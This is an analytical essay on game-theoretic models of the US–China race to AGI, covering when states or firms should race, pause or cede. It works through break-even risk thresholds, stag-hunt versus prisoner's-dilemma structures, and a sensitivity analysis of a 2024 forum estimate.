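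Tan's assumptions give some reason to think that it does, since π grows with the time spent on research. He compares leading and following at the same moment, so if one state declines to deploy, its rival deploys at once, with no extra time for safety. But he also argues that a leader who could verify that its rival was far from deploying would stop worrying about preemption and wait for the survival threshold. A state that visibly and reliably gave up would put its rival in this position.

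In the example with learning over time, the rival would then have no reason to deploy after ten months and would wait at least three years and nine months. By then, the state that gave up would expect to lose about 1.5 instead of 6.7. If the rival deployed after ten months anyway, the state would lose the same 6.7 as if it had raced. Giving up therefore looks like a good move for either state, but only if it can commit to staying out. Three years later it would still gain by deploying a day before its rival, and a rival that suspected this would not wait. The firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also benefit from commitment. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly promise to move more slowly and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all can end up better off.

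Verification would make such a promise easier to believe, but Tan warns that it could also show a laggard that its rival is about to succeed, and that the laggard might then deploy an unfinished system in self-defense.

Both sides might also pause together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes two firms that can choose any speed from a full stop to a full sprint while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Firms that are level both pause when their technology is only a little ahead, letting safety catch up, although Tan's cancellation might suggest a permanent race. If their technology is too far ahead, they race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits a model of this design to Fudenberg and Koh, and reports that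 a low risk sustains perpetual racing while a high risk rules it out. Restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

The risk in that model depends on what the firms do, so each can reduce it by stopping. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause can also lower the risk, and a bad enough catastrophe stops the race. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* compares states' strategies under different beliefs about its costs and timing.

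### Pausing from behind

A state that is bound to lose has a simpler reason to stop. In November 2025, a blogger set out the case for pausing from behind, or "losing heroically." The case rests on four conditions. The laggard must have no chance of catching up if both sides keep their current speeds. The leader must be unwilling to slow down enough, out of caution, to let the laggard pass. The laggard must prefer living under the leader to an AI takeover. And whoever first reaches some critical level of capability must gain control of the world, so that the runner-up gains nothing.

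Under these conditions, the laggard will lose whatever it does and can affect only how dangerous the leader's AGI is. Tan's formula for the follower supports this, because the follower's payoff rises with π and the follower gains whenever the leader takes more care. Suppose v is 0.9, and pressure from behind would raise the leader's risk from 15% to 20%. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 to the laggard and ceding is worth 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, so racing would leave the laggard worse off.

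The laggard doesn't have to be sure that the leader will respond, or think that the overall risk is high. If there is a one-in-five chance that the leader would pause, and a pause would cut the risk by five percentage points, the laggard lowers the expected risk by one point and gives up nothing it could have won.

The leader can pause in turn without losing the race if it would notice the laggard restarting and could stay ahead by restarting too, and if no breakthrough in the meantime would let the laggard overtake it. It then chooses between winning at higher risk and winning at lower risk, and how long it pauses depends on how much delay it would accept for the extra safety.

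Few laggards know that they cannot win. A Chinese lag of four to nine months does not clearly meet the first condition, and if America raced harder to make China's defeat certain, it would increase the danger that the pause is meant to reduce. The chance of winning that would justify racing depends on v. Suppose the laggard's own AGI would also carry a 20% risk. With v at 0.9, the laggard should race only if its chance of winning is above 56%. With v at 0.5, a chance of just over 6% is enough. A laggard that could tolerate defeat should therefore stop racing long before its position is hopeless, but one that dreads defeat will race even when it is unlikely to win.

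The blogger makes an exception for a laggard who thinks the leader is so evil that an AI takeover would be better. For this laggard v is negative, and the conclusion reverses. With v at −0.2 and the same risks, ceding is worth −0.17 and racing −0.16, because racing slightly lowers the chance that the leader wins and survives. A laggard with no hope of winning would then race as hard as possible to cause the catastrophe. Another exception arises if AI progress is slow and the technology favors defense, because a second-rate superintelligence could then be well worth having.

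In May 2026, the blogger, who no longer thought a short pause was nearly long enough to solve alignment and doubted that AI progress would be smooth enough for the scenario to play out, added a note mostly disowning the argument. The doubt about alignment makes the benefit smaller but doesn't give a hopeless laggard a reason to race. The doubt about smooth progress is more damaging, because if capabilities advance in sudden jumps, a laggard can never be sure it has lost.

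People who fall behind may not behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player one and a half steps instead of one and earned more immediately, but it raised that player's chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it.

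The researchers looked for the effect of falling behind only after their original predictions had failed, and its statistical significance depends on whether the analysis includes each player's first move. Players who were behind could still catch up, unlike the laggard in the blogger's argument, and the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore did not test cancellation. Players often chose speed even when the maximum risk was 90% and fell entirely on them.

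## Game models in which a high enough cost of catastrophe stops the race

In Tan's basic model (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), the danger doesn't affect either state's decision to race, because both run the same risk and neither can change it by waiting. In other game theorists' models, each side can choose how much risk to run, or both sides can hold back. A bad enough catastrophe can then stop the race, but how bad it has to be depends heavily on whether the rival is stopping too.

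### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, models several teams trying to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0, which means no precautions, and 1, which means no risk. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Accepting ten more percentage points of risk therefore raises a team's score as much as 0.1 of extra capability would.

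The teams' enmity, e, equals 1 − v, so a rival's success is worth 1 − e to them.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. To overtake, the other team must set its safety level below the leader's by at least Δ. If the leader's level is s, overtaking is worth s − Δ to the other team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that its rival will not undercut:

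s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e

With v at 0.8, enmity is 0.2, and a leader ahead by 0.1 can keep its lead only with a safety level of 0.5 or lower, which means at least a 50% chance of disaster. At that level, its rival could win only by running a 60% risk, which is exactly the rival's break-even probability, 1 − 0.8 × 0.5. The leader in the game anticipates that taking more care would tempt its rival to overtake, so it has to run a large risk itself.

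A worse catastrophe pushes v toward 1 and enmity toward 0, which shrinks the lead a team needs for complete safety. Fear of disaster can therefore stop teams from cutting corners. Aschenbrenner's advice to get far ahead and use the lead for safety follows the same logic, but because the formula divides the lead by the enmity, halving the enmity gives the leader as much room for safety as doubling the lead.

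Armstrong and colleagues also work out the chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability, and when they know nobody's, not even their own. With µ at 2, their formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
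| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

In the model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that discovers a close competitor has a strong reason to cut corners. But once teams know their own capability, also knowing their rivals' can lower the risk. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ reduced to 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

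These results depend on the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption and find that races are usually safer when small leads matter less. They also find that states may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners if they learn they are close. Publishing estimates of the gap between America and China could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how large the gap is and how much a lead of a few months matters.

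*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the laggard is weak or the rivalry is only moderate, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

### When the rival might hold back too

In Armstrong's model, teams choose how carefully to build AI, but one of them always builds it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the philosophy teacher's August 2026 essay, lets both players pause, in which case neither builds it.

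People who think agreements are hopeless usually picture this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both paused. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view, which it opposes, with payoffs of 4 for building alone, 3 each if both pause, 2 each if both build and 0 for pausing alone. With these payoffs, a promise to pause is worthless, because a player who breaks it while the other pauses gets 4 instead of 3.

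In a stag hunt, each player prefers to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. The game has two equilibria, both players pausing and both building. In either one, neither player can gain by changing course alone, but both are better off when both pause. An agreement to pause does not need penalties to hold, but each side must be confident that the other is keeping it.

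Which of these games the AI race resembles depends on the chance of disaster, q. Let W be the value of winning safely, L the value of losing to a rival's safe AI, and D the value of doom, with L and D both negative. The essay gives each player an even chance if both build. A player who builds alone can expect

(1 − q)W − q|D|

and mutual restraint gives 0. The two are equal when

q* = W/(W + |D|)

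If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, q* is 50%. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Below q* the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. With the essay's middle case, in which W is 1, L is −1 and D is −9, a player's payoffs change as follows:

| Choices | Payoff if q is 5% | Payoff if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Build while the rival pauses | 0.5 | −1.0 |
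| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Pause while the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5% risk, building alone is the best outcome, so both sides would have a reason to cheat on an agreement. At 20%, a side that cheats while its rival keeps the agreement ends up one point worse off.

The essay assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. This places a world without AGI halfway between the rival's safe win and one's own, so in the common notation the threshold q* equals (1 − v)/2. The three examples correspond to v at 0, 0.8 and 0.98. A commenter objects that winning might be better than doom is bad, since the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe. If winning were three times as good as doom is bad, the threshold would rise to 75%. But under the essay's symmetry, losing would then be three times as bad as doom. The same commenter doubts this,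 because most of a player's values would probably survive a victory by a rival who shares many of them.

All these thresholds apply to a rival who pauses. Against a rival who builds, the relevant payoffs are the last two rows of the table. Building is better there by

½(1 − q)(W − L)

which is positive at every risk below certainty. Doom is equally likely in both rows, so D has cancelled, as it does in Tan's model. The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%." It refutes him about a rival who is known to be pausing. His worry, though, was a rival who builds in secret, and with these payoffs no probability short of 100% would justify pausing beside such a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. They think that certainty is implausible,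 and that a state can influence whether its opponent races.

The cost of losing affects how much a player must trust its rival, although it does not affect q*. At a 20% risk with the payoffs above, pausing is the better choice if the player is at least 44% sure that the rival will pause. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, which lowers v from 0.8 to 0.4, the game would still be a stag hunt, but the player would have to be 71% sure.

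The argument for building when a rival builds also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause the disaster. In a reply to comments, the essay's author says that if a loser's misaligned AI could still cause doom, mutual pausing could be the only equilibrium when the risk is high. In the extreme case, either AI can doom everyone and the two risks are independent. With v at 0.8, pausing is then better even when the rival builds, once each AI's risk exceeds about 11%. The threshold falls from 100% to 11% because a player who builds now adds to the total risk.

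### A pause that might still win

Roussel and colleagues give a state another reason to pause beside a racing rival, which is that it might win anyway. Their two states are a frontrunner and a laggard, separated by a capability gap Δ. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe that the researchers base on expert surveys, or pauses, with no risk. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

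1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

This is a contest function, which turns a lead into a chance of winning. A small lead is decisive when σ is small, but luck matters more as σ grows. A state that races while its rival pauses improves its relative position by 0.15 and accepts a risk of 0.15.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds it. In their model, pausing means building slowly and safely, a much milder sacrifice than the pause in the August 2026 essay.

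If the states are level and σ is 0.1, the possible outcomes for one state are:

| Choices | Own safe win | Rival's safe win | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Race while the rival pauses | 69.5% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |
| Pause while the rival races | 18.2% | 69.5% | 12.3% |

As before, W is the winner's advantage and C is the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose the winner takes everything, so that W is 1 and losing without a catastrophe is worth nothing. A state that breaks a mutual pause then raises its chance of a safe victory by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by 12.3 points, so pausing is better once C exceeds about 1.6. If its rival is racing, pausing lowers the state's chance of a safe victory by 24.3 points and the chance of a catastrophe by only 2.7 points, so C has to exceed about 8.9 before pausing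 is better.

In general, let r be the risk of racing and k a state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. The state should pause beside a pausing rival when C is at least

(W/r)(1 − exp(−r/σ))k − 1

and beside a racing rival when C is at least

((1 − r)W/r)(exp(r/σ) − 1)k − 1

The frontrunner and the laggard have different values of k, so there are four thresholds in all. These divide the possibilities into four cases, which the researchers call worlds.

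When the two states are level, both race if C is below 1.6, a world the researchers call Preemption. From 1.6 to 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, called Trust. Above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does, which is called Safe Harmony. The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when one state is ahead. If the frontrunner leads by 0.2 and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Racing alone raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which it considers worth the danger. The frontrunner pauses because it is already likely to win and has more to lose from an accident.

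Enmity in Armstrong's model equals W/(1 + C) on Roussel and colleagues' scale, so a terrible catastrophe is equivalent to a low level of enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues had already analyzed. Letting C exceed 1 is therefore not a departure from that model, although Roussel and colleagues present it as one. Their model does differ in that luck affects who wins and states can only race or pause. W and C affect the decision only through v. With σ at 0.1, a state that is level with its rival should pause if v is above 0.61 when the rival pauses, or above 0.90 when the rival races. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the thresholds for C to 0.8 and 5.9 but leaves those for v unchanged.

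Luck matters most for a state facing a rival who races:

| σ | Chance that a lone pauser wins | C needed to pause beside a pausing rival | C needed to pause beside a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 2.2 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A state that pauses alone makes the world safer only if it still wins. If pausing guaranteed defeat, the risk would be 15% whatever the state did, and no value of C would be high enough to make it pause. Whether a high C can stop a state while its rival races therefore depends on the slower builder's chance of winning. With American and Chinese models only months apart, that chance may not be negligible. But Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect AI to accelerate its own development, which would make a small lead more decisive.

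The model also ties speed to danger, because the risk a state accepts is the speed it gains. This has a strange result when the risk is something other than 15%. For level rivals with σ at 0.1 and W at 1, the formulas give:

| Risk of racing | C needed to pause beside a pausing rival | C needed to pause beside a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21 |

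A more dangerous race makes a state readier to keep a mutual pause but less ready to pause alone. In the model, doubling the risk also doubles a racing rival's head start, so a lone pauser almost never wins. That assumption makes sense if the extra danger comes from cutting more corners, but not if engineers discover that their existing methods are twice as dangerous as they thought, since the discovery makes nobody faster. If the risk rises to 30% but the speed advantage stays the same, the threshold for pausing while the rival races falls from 8.9 to 3.1. Such a discovery should then make pausing more attractive whatever the rival does.

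Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because states increasingly see the cost of losing control as high. They cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments founded after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not whether they have raised their estimate of the cost or of the probability. The difference matters in this model because a higher cost, C, always favors pausing, whereas a higher probability can favor racing.

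### Restraint that lasts only while both sides keep it

In a simpler model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, two countries each choose baseline development or accelerated development, which puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one-half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which covers loss of control as well as misuse and conflict between great powers.

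A country that breaks mutual restraint raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x and incurs the cost. Restraint is therefore stable if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a baseline country has a one-in-five chance of beating an accelerating one. Breaking the agreement then gains a country 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2.4, and in a coordination game with the same structure as a stag hunt if c is above 2.4.

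Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the cost of catastrophe, c, becomes. Once one country accelerates, both incur c whatever the other does, so the second country loses nothing by accelerating too and improves its chance of coming first. The model applies c even if the cautious country wins, so a country that pauses alone cannot hope to avoid the cost by winning, as it can in Roussel's model.

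The researchers acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the danger, which would change the game. In the example, if the cost rose from 3 when one country accelerated to 6 when both did, a country would gain 2.4 and lose 3 by joining its rival, so it would do better to hold back.

AGI will probably not arrive the moment two governments choose their policies, so the researchers also study a race in rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and if it does not, the countries collect interim returns from the AI they already have. Suppose each country fixes its policy in advance and c is 1 in the example, so breaking an agreement gains a net 1.4 if AGI arrives. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only when its interim returns are at least 1.4 higher per round than a country would get by accelerating alone. If the chance is one in ten, an advantage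 of 0.16 is enough.

Restraint may not have any such advantage, since a country that accelerates may also have better products to sell. But because countries can respond to each other over time, they can agree to hold back and threaten to accelerate permanently if either side cheats. This can work if AGI is unlikely in any one round and both countries earn more per round when both hold back than when both accelerate. Each country must also be able to notice cheating before AGI arrives, which is why the researchers emphasize verification so heavily.

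*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, starts with a game in which cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game and adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike make the rivalry more unstable. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate as the race continues.

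Danger also accumulates in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model of two firms that can pause or sprint. If both sprint, their profits grow faster than if both advance only as quickly as safety research allows. They do better by keeping pace with safety research when the yearly risk from sprinting exceeds the extra growth. For example, if sprinting made profits grow by 20% a year and safety advanced at half the maximum speed, the extra growth would be ten percentage points, so the yearly risk would have to exceed 10%.

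The paper finds that both racing and restraint are equilibria in a middle range of risk, between the low risks that sustain racing and the high risks that rule it out. The finding that high risk rules out racing is more hopeful than RAND's result, and it comes from letting firms respond to each other. A firm with a clear lead can reduce the danger to both by stopping until its rival catches up, and the rival then has the same reason to be careful. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress does not eliminate the racing equilibrium. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and the paper notes that restraint would be easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

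### The thresholds on one scale

These thresholds look incompatible partly because the models assume different rivals. The table below converts the thresholds that involve a single chance of disaster into break-even probabilities. The conversion assumes that the rival runs the same risk if it races, except in Armstrong's model, where the leader's risk is set at 15%. The figures for Roussel's model assume level rivals, σ at 0.1 and a fixed speed advantage from racing. The figures for RAND's model set x at 0.18, to match a lone pauser's chance of winning in Roussel's model, and count a disaster as the loss of a prize worth 1.

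| Model | What the rival does | Break-even probability (q*) | q* if v is 0.5 | q* if v is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Pauses, so that nobody builds | (1 − v)/2 | 25% | 10% |
| Roussel and colleagues | Pauses, but may build safely | 0.39(1 − v) | 19% | 8% |
| RAND | Stays at baseline | (0.5 − x)(1 − v) | 16% | 6% |
| Roussel and colleagues | Races, but may lose to a pauser | 1.74(1 − v)/[1 + 1.74(1 − v)] | 47% | 26% |
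| Armstrong and colleagues | Leads and builds at a 15% risk | 1 − 0.85v | 58% | 32% |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Builds | 100% for any v below 1 | 100% | 100% |
| RAND | Accelerates | 100% for any v below 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Tan, leaving out the cost of building | Deploys at once | 100% for any v below 1 | 100% | 100% |

In every one of these models, a government that puts the risk at 15% and v at 0.8 should hold back if its rival does and race if its rival races. If it lowers v to 0.5, it should race whatever the rival does. The threshold varies widely between models, but a government in this position would reach the same decision under any of them, provided that it knows what its rival is doing.

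## Numerical estimates for the United States and China, and how easily they reverse

Game theorists leave the risks and values as variables, and very few people have estimated them for the United States and China. The fullest attempt is a 2024 forum post. Its author, tired of arguments about pausing AI in which neither side gave numbers, calculated that racing was slightly better than ceding and was surprised by the result.

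### The 2024 estimate

The post compares two American policies. Under the first, the United States races China to build transformative AI, which can be treated as AGI for this calculation. Under the second, it gives up the race, tries to persuade other countries not to build the technology, and shares the useful results of its safety research. China still builds it, but takes about four years longer than it would have in a race.

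The author gives extinction a value of 0. A value of 1 goes to a future in which an international consortium builds AGI first, without time pressure. The post's figures, averaged in the same way as for the break-even formula, are:

| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe | Value without catastrophe | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| America wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
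| America cedes and China builds | 15% | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| A consortium builds | 2% | 1.00 | 0.980 |

The author estimates a higher misalignment risk for China than for the United States because the alignment problem gets less attention in China. The gap is small because the author suspects that success depends more on the problem's difficulty than on people's effort. If the United States cedes the race, the author lowers China's risk by five percentage points, since China would no longer have a competitor to beat.

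Either country could win a race, so the estimate also depends on America's chance of winning. The author uses two bell curves to model when each country might succeed. For the United States, one curve centers on 2035 and carries 70% of the weight, while a much wider one centers on 2060. China's curves have the same shape but come a year later. A Monte Carlo program draws a date for each country 100,000 times, and the country with the earlier date wins. On average, racing is worth 0.754 and ceding 0.722.

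Because the program draws its inputs independently of one another, their averages are enough to reproduce the result by hand. The curves give America a 53% chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.53 × 0.855 + 0.47 × 0.64, or 0.754. Other curves with the same averages would give the same answer, so this estimate would not change even if one of the characters in the post's dialogue is right that bell curves are a poor description of how good the future might be.

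With America's own safe win worth 1, v in the break-even formula is 0.89 if China builds alone and 0.84 if China wins a race. America's break-even probability is then about 16%, above the 10% risk that the post assumes.

### Why racing comes out ahead

On these inputs, racing hardly changes the overall chance of catastrophe. If America races, it wins 53% of the time with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and China wins 47% of the time with a 20% risk. The average risk is 14.7%, compared with 15% if America cedes. Racing makes a Chinese victory more dangerous, but it also replaces about half of the Chinese victories with safer American ones, and the two effects almost cancel out.

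The risk of catastrophe therefore cancels out of the comparison, much as it does in Tan's model, and the choice depends on who would do more good with a safe AGI. Safe futures are worth 0.88 on average after racing and 0.85 after ceding. Anyone who believes that racing makes catastrophe more likely disagrees with these inputs.

The author is one of those people. The author later told a commenter that the figures in the post were meant to suit a median reader. The author's own estimate of the chance of doom was about 60%, mostly from race scenarios, and about 45% if there was no race. Using 60% for both racing outcomes and 45% for ceding, with everything else unchanged, makes racing worth 0.35 and ceding 0.47. On these estimates, ceding wins by a much larger margin than racing does in the post.

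The values matter as much as the risks. Suppose a reader accepts the author's personal risk estimates but thinks Chinese-led futures are worth half as much as the post does, 0.40 after a race and 0.425 after ceding. Racing is then worth 0.28 and ceding 0.23, so racing is again the better choice. With the post's original risks and these lower values, America should race at any misalignment risk of its own up to 58%, so the case for racing is not fragile for a reader with a dark view of Chinese rule.

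### How far each input can move

The post does not test how its result responds to changes in the inputs. Repeating the sum with one input changed at a time shows where racing and ceding become equal:

| Input | Figure in the post | Ceding is better if the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| America's risk if it wins | 10% | above 16% |
| China's risk if it wins a race | 20% | above 29% |
| China's risk if America cedes | 15% | below 11% |
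| America's chance of winning | 53% | below 38% |
| Value of America's safe win | 0.95 | below 0.88 |
| Value of China's safe win in a race | 0.80 | below 0.71 |
| Value of China's safe win if America cedes | 0.85 | above 0.89 |

Most of these changes are small. If a patient China would run an 11% risk instead of 15%, the verdict no longer holds. Smaller changes to two inputs together can have the same effect. If America's risk in a race and China's risk after an American withdrawal are both 13%, racing and ceding are each worth about 0.74.

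The risks in the table are one person's guesses. In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, another forecaster, Scott Alexander, says he thinks the chance of doom would differ by 20 percentage points between a very good alignment team with plenty of computing power and several years to work, and a mediocre team whose company rushes it. In the forum estimate, a race adds only five points to China's risk. If it added 14, about two-thirds of Alexander's gap, ceding would be better even if America stayed as careful as the post assumes. But his gap reflects the quality of the team as well as the time it has, so a race alone might not produce all of it.

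### Slowing down without giving up

A commenter raised a more basic problem with the post, which assumes that China is certain to build AGI first if the United States does not race. Each side tends to speed up when the other does, so if the United States slowed down, there would be a good chance that China would too.

The author agreed, but did not know how to model the options that fall between racing and ceding. For instance, America might slow down and still have a better than even chance of winning. The commenter suggested giving America some chance of winning without a race.

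Suppose America slows down, gains nothing in safety for its own AI, and wins less often than it would in a race. If China wins, it has had no close competitor, so by the post's figures its victory is worth 0.7225 instead of 0.64. Slowing down then beats racing as long as America keeps at least a 24% chance of coming first. America could lose more than half of its chance of winning and still be better off, because losing to a rival that didn't have to rush is less dangerous.

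The commenter also disputed the risk estimates. He thought that racing is very bad for safety and that America's leading companies were not doing a good job, so an unhurried China might well be safer than a hurried America, though he called this debatable. If China were safer, the result would reverse, since ceding is already better when China's risk without a race equals America's 10%.

He had built his own model a few weeks before reading the post. Racing was bad in that model, and he had to strain the inputs to get a different result. In another discussion he reported that, on his first guesses, racing destroyed about half the expected value of the future. A critic there summarized the main inputs as racing raising America's chance of winning from 70% to 75% and lowering the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 25%.

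The result was hard to reverse with those inputs because halving the chance of success halves the value of the future, and the extra five points of winning chance recover very little of the loss. Even if a safe Chinese victory were worth nothing, racing would still reduce the expected value by 46%. Racing would be the better choice only if v were below about −1.9. A Chinese victory would then have to be almost twice as far below loss of control as an American victory is above it, a view that almost nobody holds.

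The forum estimate and the commenter's model disagree mainly because they compare racing with different alternatives. In the forum estimate, racing raises America's chance of winning from zero to 53%, while in the commenter's model it adds only five percentage points, because America keeps most of its lead if it doesn't race. His critic objected that if America paused alone and indefinitely, its chance of winning would surely be below 70%. The commenter agreed that his model covered racing, not pausing, but he thought both were points on a single scale of speed.

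His assumptions about safety can also be applied to giving up the race altogether. Suppose racing gave America a 75% chance of winning and left a 25% chance of solving alignment whoever won, while ceding guaranteed a Chinese victory but raised the chance of solving alignment to 50%. Ceding would then be better whenever v was above 0.43, so it would appeal to anyone who thinks a safe Chinese victory would be half as good as a safe American one.

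In the same discussion, the commenter argued that opposing a unilateral American pause on safety grounds requires four beliefs: that alignment is basically easy, that foreign developers are uninterested in safety, that they would catch up quickly, and that they would be very unlikely to slow down in response. He thought only the one about catching up was more or less true. His critic replied that his own opposition did not depend on all four, and the break-even formula supports the critic on the choice between racing and ceding. Even if alignment were so hard that an unopposed China had a 70% chance of losing control, a person with v at 0.2 would accept up to 24 extra percentage points of risk to win instead.

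Like the break-even formula, the forum estimate takes the rival's behavior as given. If we swap the countries' names in the post and give China its 47% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.74 to a Chinese official and ceding is worth 0.72. Both governments would choose to race for a gain of a few hundredths, although both would value a consortium at 0.98.

### Who would win

The 53% figure is the weakest technical step in the post. The bell curves mostly describe uncertainty about how hard AGI is to build, and that difficulty is the same in both countries. If AGI needs far more computing power than expected, it will come late in both. But the program draws each country's date independently. In 42% of the draws, one country's date comes from the early curve and the other's from the late curve, and the two dates are typically about 25 years apart.

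The author noticed this problem and thought it might affect the outcome slightly, but the effect could be larger. Suppose both countries share an underlying date and America's lead is one year on average, with a standard deviation of two years. America then wins 69% of the time. Racing is worth 0.79, its advantage over ceding doubles, and the risk America can tolerate rises from 16% to 20%. If the lead were certain to hold, that limit would be 24%.

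A one-year lead may have been reasonable in 2024, but most recent estimates put China four to nine months behind. With a six-month lead and the same uncertainty, America's chance of winning is about 60%, which is closer to the post's figure. Moving both countries' curves forward by five years would not change the result, because the calculation uses the dates only to determine which country comes first.

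For someone who shares the author's personal view of the risk, ceding would be better than racing even if America were certain to win. Racing at a 60% risk would be worth 0.38, and ceding at a 45% risk would be worth 0.47.

The estimate also leaves out the extra years people would live before AGI if America ceded the race. The author points this out but gives those years no value, because their value depends on whether life after AGI is better than life before it. The author expects it to be better, though the Neolithic revolution is a reason for doubt, since farming may have made life worse for the people who lived through its arrival.

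### The chance of an agreement

Besides racing and ceding, the post considers a more active policy, in which the United States tries to bring China into the consortium, for example by building small AI systems that demonstrate how alignment can fail. If China doesn't join, the United States cedes. With a 10% chance of success, this policy is worth 0.748, slightly less than racing. With a 20% chance, it is worth 0.774, comfortably more than racing.

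The author concludes that a 20% chance is enough, but the two policies are equal at between 12% and 13%, since each percentage point of success replaces a future worth about 0.72 with one worth 0.98. This matters for the post's argument because the true threshold is much closer to 10%, which the character who favors racing says doesn't sound crazy, than to 20%, which he says is too high to believe.

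Lawfare has made a similar case without probabilities. In its analogy, two runners at the starting line can agree to cancel the race, so that nobody wins the prize or is punished for losing, and things stay as they are. The closer the United States and China are to parity, the more seriously each has to take the possibility of losing, and the better cancellation looks. Likewise, in the forum estimate, if America's chance of winning were exactly half, racing would be worth a little less and the necessary chance of agreement would fall to about 10%.

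Alexander thinks that if the United States decided today that it wanted to pause AI and approached China, there is a 15% chance that the negotiations would produce a well-designed pause that satisfied both governments and most of the AI safety community. He notes that Chinese leaders have said they worry about AI, and that a country that is behind gains from almost anything that buys time. But he also notes that China has a reputation among Washington's China experts as a bad negotiating partner. He expects the Trump administration to mishandle the talks, and thinks the two leaders might not trust even a sound scheme for checking compliance.

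His 15% is only just above the 12% that the post's figures require, and the two numbers refer to different things. The post assumes that an agreement leads to a consortium with a 2% risk of catastrophe, but a pause might reduce the risk much less. Alexander puts the chance of doom at 20% and admits that a good chance of a pause should lower it. He hasn't lowered it, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger.

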